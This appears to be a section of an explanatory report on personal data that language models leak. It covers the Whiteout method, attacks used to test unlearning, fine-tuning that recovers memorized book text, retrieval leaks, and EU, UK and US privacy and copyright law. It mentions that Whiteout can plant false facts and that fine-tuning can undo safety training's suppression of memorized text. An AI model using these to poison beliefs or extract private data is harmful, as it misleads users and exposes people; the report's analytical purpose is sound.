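*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a three-step method that replaces the private value with a false one.

1. Choose an invented value in the same format. For a home address, code combines a common street name with a real city and uses a postal checker to confirm that the address doesn't exist.
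2. Have the model itself write about ten varied sentences that give the invented value as the person's own.
3. Fine-tune the model on those sentences in the ordinary way.

The training lowers the probability of the real address only indirectly. It makes the invented address more likely, and the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1.

Ha and colleagues tested Whiteout on seven models, using birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. Before Whiteout, the six open models gave the real value in 88% to almost 100% of answers. Afterwards, none of the seven gave it. They tested each protected item with 100 queries, so the true rate for any single item could still be up to about 3%. Ten sentences were enough even when the model had originally trained on 1,000 examples of the real value. On GPT-4o-mini, protecting and testing one item cost about $0.14.

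The table shows scores on three general reasoning tests for Llama 3.2, a small open model. Every method in it stopped all the leaks.

| Method | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Whiteout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Refusal training | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

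The comparison puts Whiteout's rivals at a disadvantage because Ha and colleagues ran them without a retain set. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a model lost 18% of its performance under gradient ascent with a retention penalty and nearly all of it without one. Whiteout does have the advantage of needing no retain set, but the gap in the table is probably larger than a careful developer would see.

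The researchers also attacked three treated models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with jailbreak prompts, two kinds of 4-bit rounding, and relearning on the real data of four out of five protected people. All of these attacks failed completely. The results are strong, but the researchers had inserted many of the private values through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests on inserted facts can make removal look more robust than it is. The listed attacks also don't include picking the least likely tokens, and nobody tested phone numbers.

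Whiteout also makes the model state something false. That can help a later investigation, because the invented address in an answer probably came from the weights, while the real address more likely came from the context. But the same method can insert other false claims. Ha and colleagues used five sentences to make two models place the White House in Salt Lake City. A developer that offers this repair must therefore check who is asking for it and what they want to change.

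### Can fine-tuning restore text that a model stopped producing?

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can alter a model without having its weights. Liu and colleagues used such services to train GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand plot summaries into full prose, and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same task. When given summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced long stretches of those books word for word, some over 460 words, even when the fine-tuning had used only novels by a different author. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories restored much less of this verbatim recall.

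Liu and colleagues mainly measured the share of a book's words covered by matches of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts per passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, coverage was 92% before the model was trained to act as an assistant, 10.5–24.5% afterwards, and 49.7–80.3% after the new fine-tuning. They conclude that assistant training hides memorized text without removing it.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) calls the coverage measure invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, which can occur by coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also supplied names, events and their order, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from the prompt. In 24 of the 243 results, coverage was 20–51% although no attempt matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it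 was asked for. Cooper estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, which makes this an impractical way to pirate a book.

The current version of the paper partly addresses this. In the tests on other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words came from matches of five to nine words and 5.6% from matches of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, long matches account for roughly 3% of a typical book, though for GPT-4o they cover 69% of *Coraline*. Liu and colleagues also compared each book with text generated for unrelated books and found 11% coverage by chance. That comparison can't measure how much the summaries give away, because none of those prompts described the book being scored. Cooper's preferred control, a book published after the model's training ended, would measure that.

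Cooper agrees that the long matches are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal text a model memorized earlier, which is the point that matters most for private data. How much it restores remains uncertain. A chatbot that has stopped giving Dana's number may still hold it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a similar effect, in which some emails that researchers couldn't extract at one stage of training became extractable after more training. A developer should therefore repeat its checks after each new round of training.

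### Retraining and withdrawal

Retraining without the record is the surest way to remove it from the weights, if the developer finds every copy. How much retraining this takes depends on when the model learned the record. If Dana's number was only in the company's fine-tuning data, the operator can go back to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without it. If the number was in the pre-training data, the developer has to train the model from scratch, which is rarely practical for one person's complaint.

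Retraining can also expose other people's data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), researchers removed the training examples that were easiest to attack and retrained the model. They expected privacy to improve 15-fold, but it only doubled, because examples that had been safe became vulnerable. *Privacy Ripple Effects* reports the same pattern for emails in language models. Tests after retraining should cover other people's records as well as Dana's.

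Withdrawing a model stops the leak at once if the developer runs it on its own servers. It does much less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### Moving private data from training to retrieval

An operator can avoid much of this trouble by keeping private records out of training and supplying them through retrieval. A document store lets the operator restrict access to records and delete them, which model weights don't. Zeng and others reported in 2024 that adding retrieval reduced leakage of a model's training data but exposed the documents in the store to extraction. A likely reason for the reduction is that the model draws on the retrieved text instead of its weights.

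Later work has made the risk to the document store in this trade-off look more serious. Attackers now try to copy whole stores, and CanaryRAG was developed in response. Fairoze and colleagues also recovered secrets that the answers never stated. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so if the search returns nothing or a user turns it off, the model can recall as much training data as before. Operators should test for training data leaks with retrieval on and off, and test for leaks from the store using an ordinary employee's account.

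### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose only the contact list holds Dana's number, but the company assumes its fine-tuned model memorized it. The company removes Dana's record from the training data, repeats the fine-tuning and relaunches the assistant. The next employee who asks still gets the number, because the search still returns the list. Meanwhile, everyone else on the list has been exposed too. The company could have found the list in the context by searching the trace before it paid for training.

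Suppose both the list and the weights hold the number. The company deletes the list, its embeddings and its backups, searches the store, finds nothing and closes the complaint. But the assistant can still produce the number from its weights alone, and does so almost as often as before. If the company kept no copy of the list, it can't rerun the original request to find its mistake.

Before closing the complaint, the company could have caught the error by asking the model for Dana's number many times with an empty context. Repairing the context and then running this test costs little, and the company needs to pay for changes to the weights only if the number still appears.

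## Who is liable for each kind of leak?

Liability depends mostly on each company's role in handling the data, and the source of the leak helps show which role matters. The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version when it left the EU. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, so Dana's mobile number counts even if it appears on a public conference page.

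### Controllers and processors

A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for a controller and may act only on the controller's instructions. The role depends on the activity, so one company can be a controller for one use of a record and a processor for another.

Dana's employer decided to connect staff records to the assistant, so the employer is a controller. The software company that supplies the assistant is a processor when it runs the model on an employee's question. If that company also uses employees' chats to train its next model, it becomes a controller for the training and needs its own legal ground. A consumer chatbot has no employer in between, so the company that runs it is normally the controller. A developer that collects web pages as training data is the controller of that collection.

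Controllers have most of the duties. They must answer requests from the people the data describes and be able to show that they follow the law. Both controllers and processors must keep data secure, but processors owe compensation only if they broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's instructions.

A company can't pass its data protection duties to its users through its terms of service. In a 2024 report, the EU data protection authorities' task force on ChatGPT wrote that people will sooner or later type personal data into a public chatbot. If the data then reaches other users, OpenAI can't argue in its defense that its terms prohibited the input.

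### Which leaks must a company report?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The controller must record every breach. It must also report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must tell the affected people too. A processor must report any breach to the controller without undue delay.

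Suppose Dana complains at 9 a.m. on Monday, and at 4 p.m. an engineer finds the emergency contact list in the trace. Under the authorities' guidance, a company counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, so the deadline would be about 4 p.m. on Thursday. The company can send an incomplete report by then and add details later.

Misidentifying the source can make the report wrong. If the company believes the number came from one email in the employee's own chat, it will record one affected person and may not report anything. If the number actually came from a contact list of 300 people that the whole company could search, all 300 are affected. Some may be at much greater risk than Dana, such as an employee hiding from a violent former partner, who would need a warning quickly.

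The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours and creating a single place to send reports, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. The proposal would also limit reports to high-risk breaches. The EU's data protection bodies supported a higher threshold and a longer deadline in a joint opinion of February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that no obligation has changed yet, so companies must still meet the 72-hour deadline.

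### Responsibility by source

The table applies these rules to the seven candidate sources. It assumes that the person lives in the EU or the UK.

| Source | Who answers for it | Is it a notifiable breach? | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or conversation | The employer, or the chatbot company for a consumer account | Only if someone without a right to the data received it | Deletion of the chat and its copies |
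| Stored memory | The same | Usually not, if only the same user saw it | Deletion of the memory |
| Retrieved document | The organisation that runs the store; for a web page, the website and the search provider | Often, for an internal store; rarely, for a lawfully public page | Restricted access, deletion, or removal from search results |
| Tool result | The organisation that gave the model access to the tool | Yes, if the tool exposed data the user had no right to see and this creates a risk | Narrower access |
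| Weights | The developer for training, the operator for the answer | Unsettled | A block on the output; deletion from the weights is disputed |
| Mixed sessions | The operator whose servers failed, or the employer if the operator is its processor | Almost always | An explanation, and a warning if the risk is high |
| Guess | The company that controls the product's answers | Usually not | Correction or a block on the output |

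In every row, the person can also ask what data the company holds and claim compensation for harm that a GDPR infringement caused. These rights have exceptions. For example, the employer can refuse to delete Dana's number from the contact list if it needs the number for emergencies.

Liability is least obvious when the leaked data came from the prompt. An employee who pastes Dana's email into the company's approved assistant probably hasn't disclosed it to an outsider, because the supplier is the employer's processor. Pasting the same email into a personal chatbot account sends Dana's data to another controller, and the employer may have to report that as a breach, even if the chatbot never repeats the number.

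If the number came from a public page, Dana can ask the website to delete it and the search provider to stop returning it. The EU's Court of Justice held in the 2014 Google Spain case that a search engine operator is responsible for the personal data in its results, even when the page stays online. The provider of an assistant that searches the web probably has much the same responsibility.

Oversharing is harder to classify, but it is safer to treat it as a breach. The GDPR covers accidental disclosure as well as theft, and nobody had decided that all staff should see the contact list. A lawyer could still argue that the employee's access was authorised if everyone in the company had permission to open the list. When the supplier's code ignores a restriction that the customer set, as in the Copilot Chat fault, the supplier has failed as a processor, and each customer has to decide whether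 to report the leak.

A fault that mixes up users' sessions is the clearest breach because the product sends one person's data to another. The ChatGPT cache fault of March 2023 was one such fault and led to the largest GDPR fine so far against a chatbot company, though a court later annulled the fine.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

Dana can ask a company to delete personal data it holds. This right covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data, and regulators disagree about whether they do.

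In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that the weights hold statistical relationships between fragments of words, and no fragment refers to a particular person. It also doubted that extracting training data from a model proves otherwise, because such attacks can take disproportionate effort. On this view, Dana can make claims about the training data or an answer that contains the number, but can't demand changes to the weights. An operator can also use a model that its developer trained unlawfully, as long as the operator's own use follows the law.

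In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be judged case by case. Such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract a person's data directly from it and very unlikely that a user could obtain that data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

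The Board's test depends on much the same quantity as an extraction test. If a model gives Dana's number a probability of 0.9 with an empty context, it plainly holds personal data. A probability of one in a million is less clear, because the Board sets no numerical limit. Asking the model once would almost never produce the number, but at most a million numbers can have a probability that high, so someone with the weights could narrow a billion possible numbers to a million or fewer. The Board also distinguishes a model that anyone can use from one that only a few employees can reach, so the same weights might count as anonymous in one setting and not in another.

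Results from memorization research are hard to reconcile with the Hamburg position. Matched controls can show that the weights hold Dana's number in some form, and a simple question can extract some records. The Hamburg argument is still reasonable for most people in a training set, because no known method can recover their details.

Under the Board's opinion, an operator that rents a model should have made an appropriate check before using it if the weights hold personal data that the developer collected unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't make later use unlawful.

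Under California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in an AI system that is "capable of outputting" it. But the state's privacy law excludes much lawfully public information, and its right to deletion covers only data that the business collected from the person. A developer that copied Dana's number from a public page may therefore have no duty to her under that law, even if its model can output the number.

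The Commission's proposals could narrow the EU's definition of personal data, which might weaken claims over model weights. However, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data.

### What regulators have enforced

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, opened its case against OpenAI after press reports about the fault of 20 March 2023 (*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to report the breach and had lacked a proper legal basis for training on personal data. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a public awareness campaign.

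In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. During the investigation, OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland, which normally makes the Irish authority responsible for cross-border cases. The court did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the breach or could lawfully train on the data, so the annulment offers no guidance on either kind of leak.

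Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted one fine, which no longer stood. In July 2026 the same Italian authority fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists failings in its privacy notices, paperwork and protection of children, none of which concerned private data in an answer.

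In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had made up a claim that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, in an answer that correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argues that this breaks the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and that a small warning about possible mistakes isn't enough.

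ChatGPT got several family details right, which suggests that it had some record of Holmen or his family, in its training data or elsewhere, but it made up the murders. Removing the record would not necessarily stop the accusation. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, which noyb says makes the decisions about the product, so jurisdiction matters here as much as it did in Rome.

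### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

The clearest judgment on the source of a model's output comes from a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour.

GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics in plain words, for instance by requesting the chorus of "Atemlos", and the answers reproduced large parts of the songs. Web search was off, which ruled out a live web page as the source. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), comparing the songs with the answers was enough to convince the court that the model had memorized the lyrics, even without knowledge of the specific training data. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex (Taylor Wessing, 2025, quotes the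 reasoning).

OpenAI argued that its models hold patterns learned from the whole training set and don't store particular texts. The court said it didn't need to decide how memorization works, because the lyrics were in the model in a form that could reproduce them, even if the model represents text as probabilities.

OpenAI also argued that users create the answers and should be responsible for them. The court disagreed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and operated it. Responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer, but not to one who simply asks for a song.

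The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, to pay damages, and to disclose how far it had used the songs and what it had earned from them. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the judges recognised that training data is hard to remove from a model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. OpenAI could try to do this with filters or by retraining a later version. Relying on unlearning alone would be risky, since many methods leave text that others can recover. The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, MME (2026) reports, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

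Private details are short, and some, such as a blood type, are easy to guess, so a privacy case would need matched controls instead of the court's argument from length and complexity.

### Suno and Getty

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. GEMA's prompts gave the title, lyrics and style of each song but not the melody. The same Munich court found that the model had memorized the compositions, and again held the provider responsible rather than the person who typed the prompt. It also refused to treat Suno as a neutral host of other people's content. Suno can still appeal.

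GEMA ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times and submitted the most similar results, which weakens the evidence. If each run had a 1% chance of producing a strikingly similar tune by coincidence, 176 runs would produce at least one about 83% of the time. Coincidence is less of a concern here because Suno admitted that it had trained on the songs. Selection would hardly matter for an exact phone number, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

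The English High Court had reached a different result on 4 November 2025 in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model itself was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible can be an "article" under copyright law (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images v. Stability AI case*), but held that the model had never contained a copy.

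Part of the evidence was that the model was too small to hold every training image. It took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less than the training collection's 220 terabytes or so. A model that size could still hold some of the images, and the judge accepted that models can memorize images that appear many times in training, but Getty had not proved that this had happened to any of its works. The size argument would be even weaker for Dana's number, because nine digits fit into four bytes.

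Taylor Wessing therefore reads the English and German judgments as differing mainly on proof. The legal test may still differ, because Getty won permission in December 2025 to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt (2025)). The Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 10 November 2026. The English judge agreed with the Munich court on who is responsible for outputs. Some generated images carried Getty's watermark, and she held Stability responsible for the trade mark infringement because it controlled the training data (Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*).

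American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it memorized. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that courts will find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases. The European Data Protection Board's test similarly makes the legal status of the weights depend on how easily the text can be extracted.

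### A case about retrieval

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher alleges that Google trained Gemini on its news articles and that Gemini reproduced them in answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, recommended treating the two allegations separately. According to the table of contents of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), nothing supports the assumption that the articles were in the training data, but Gemini presumably did use them to answer questions.

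The Advocate General therefore advised the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical and focus on retrieval. In his view, an answer can infringe the publisher's rights if Gemini accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if the answer reuses its wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) adds that the chatbot's provider is responsible when such use is inherent in its business model, or when it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. The judges have not ruled yet and don't have to follow his advice.

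If the Court agrees, the publisher's training claim would fail for lack of evidence about the source, but its retrieval claim could succeed on the same answers.

### How far copyright rulings apply to private data

All four cases concern intellectual property, and none binds a court or authority applying privacy law. The largest difference between the two areas of law is what they protect. Szpunar stresses that a press publisher has no right over the facts in its articles, only over their expression. In a privacy case, the fact itself usually needs protection. An assistant that paraphrases a medical letter may avoid copyright infringement and still reveal the diagnosis.

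Fifty words are enough to reveal someone's name, address, bank account and illness, but a memorized passage that short may count for little in a copyright case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 American case, the court gave little weight to memorization because an expert could get no more than fifty words and punctuation marks of the plaintiffs' books from the models.

Three points in the Munich court's reasoning should still help in a privacy case. Repeated answers to simple questions, with search turned off, can show that the weights hold a text. A model can contain a text even if it stores it as probabilities, which counts against the Hamburg view. A company can't easily blame a user who asked an ordinary question.

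But OpenAI and Suno each developed and operated their own models, so those judgments don't settle who is liable when an operator rents a model from a developer. A court could hold the developer liable because it chose the training data, or the operator because it runs the service.

The Munich court also dismissed GEMA's claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters infringed their personality rights, because it did not consider the infringement serious enough. This was the claim closest to a complaint about a person, but the ruling gives little guidance on more serious falsehoods, such as an invented murder conviction.

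### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product, even if they were not at fault, and it explicitly treats software as a product. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside another company's assistant.

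The directive doesn't cover most privacy complaints. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Its recitals, the introductory text that explains the law, state that a privacy infringement does not trigger liability by itself. Dana could not use it to claim for the exposure of a phone number alone. However, a woman could claim if an assistant revealed her new address to a violent former partner who then injured her, provided that a defect in the assistant caused the injury.

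The rules on evidence may matter more to investigators. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, subject to limits such as trade secret protection. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant still has to prove the harm.

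These rules suit traces and reruns, but a court can order a company to disclose only what it still has. If the operator deleted the trace on schedule two weeks after the leak, it may have little left to disclose except a model and a document store that have both changed since.

### Breach laws in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has its own breach notification law, and most apply only to a name combined with details such as a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank account number with its access code. A company that leaked only Dana's mobile number would usually not have to give notice, but it might if it leaked Dana's Social Security number in the same way. Federal rules add duties for some organisations, such as hospitals and health insurers.

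Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. It also lets people sue for a fixed sum when poor security exposes certain sensitive records. Many state laws don't count it as a breach when an employee receives data in good faith in the course of work. That exception could cover a workplace assistant that shows a colleague's details to the wrong member of staff, although the same event could be a breach in Europe.

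### Who has to prove the source?

The operator or its supplier holds the traces, and the developer holds the training data and the weights. Dana usually has a screenshot.

European law gives Dana a right of access. A controller normally has a month to provide the personal data it holds about a person and, if that person didn't supply it, any available information about where it came from. Dana can therefore ask the employer for the source of the number. The employer may need its supplier's help to answer, and it must protect other people's data in the trace, including the employee's questions.

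The right doesn't cover records that no longer exist. Under the GDPR's recitals, a controller should not keep personal data only to answer possible future requests. An operator can still keep traces for a limited time for security, but a company that deletes them quickly isn't necessarily hiding anything. An early written request at least puts the company on notice to preserve what remains.

To get compensation, Dana has to show an infringement, actual harm and a link between the two. But the controller must prove that its security was appropriate, as the Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority. The court also accepted that fear of misuse can count as harm. In a 2024 case, where a shop had briefly handed a customer's documents to a stranger, it added that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. A controller escapes liability if it proves that it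 was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

Liability is difficult to assign when a leak has two sources and either alone would have caused it. Suppose Dana's number was both on the employer's contact list and in the developer's weights, and a rerun without the list hardly changed the result. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The employer can use the rerun to argue that it would have. The developer can argue that the number would have leaked from the list even if it had not been in the weights. If both arguments succeeded, Dana would recover nothing, even though each company had exposed the number.

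Many legal systems avoid this result. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code by legal scholars, treats two acts as causes of the harm if each alone would have caused it, and American courts often follow a similar rule. In the related case where one of several people caused the damage but nobody can establish which, Germany's civil code holds each of them liable unless they prove that their own conduct did not cause it.

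Under the GDPR, when several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing, each one responsible for what caused the harm is liable for all of it. Whichever one pays can then recover the others' shares from them. It is unclear whether the developer's training run and the employer's answer two years later count as the same processing. Dana can avoid much of this problem by suing the employer, which controlled the answer. The answer was a single disclosure whether the number came from the list or the weights, though the employer may argue that it could not have known the number was in the weights.

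The rerun results then matter mostly when the employer tries to recover part of the payment from the developer. A demand to delete the number doesn't raise the question of causation in the same way. The employer has to consider Dana's request to delete it from the list, and the developer has to consider the request to delete it from its model, even if neither company can establish which of them supplied the number that day.
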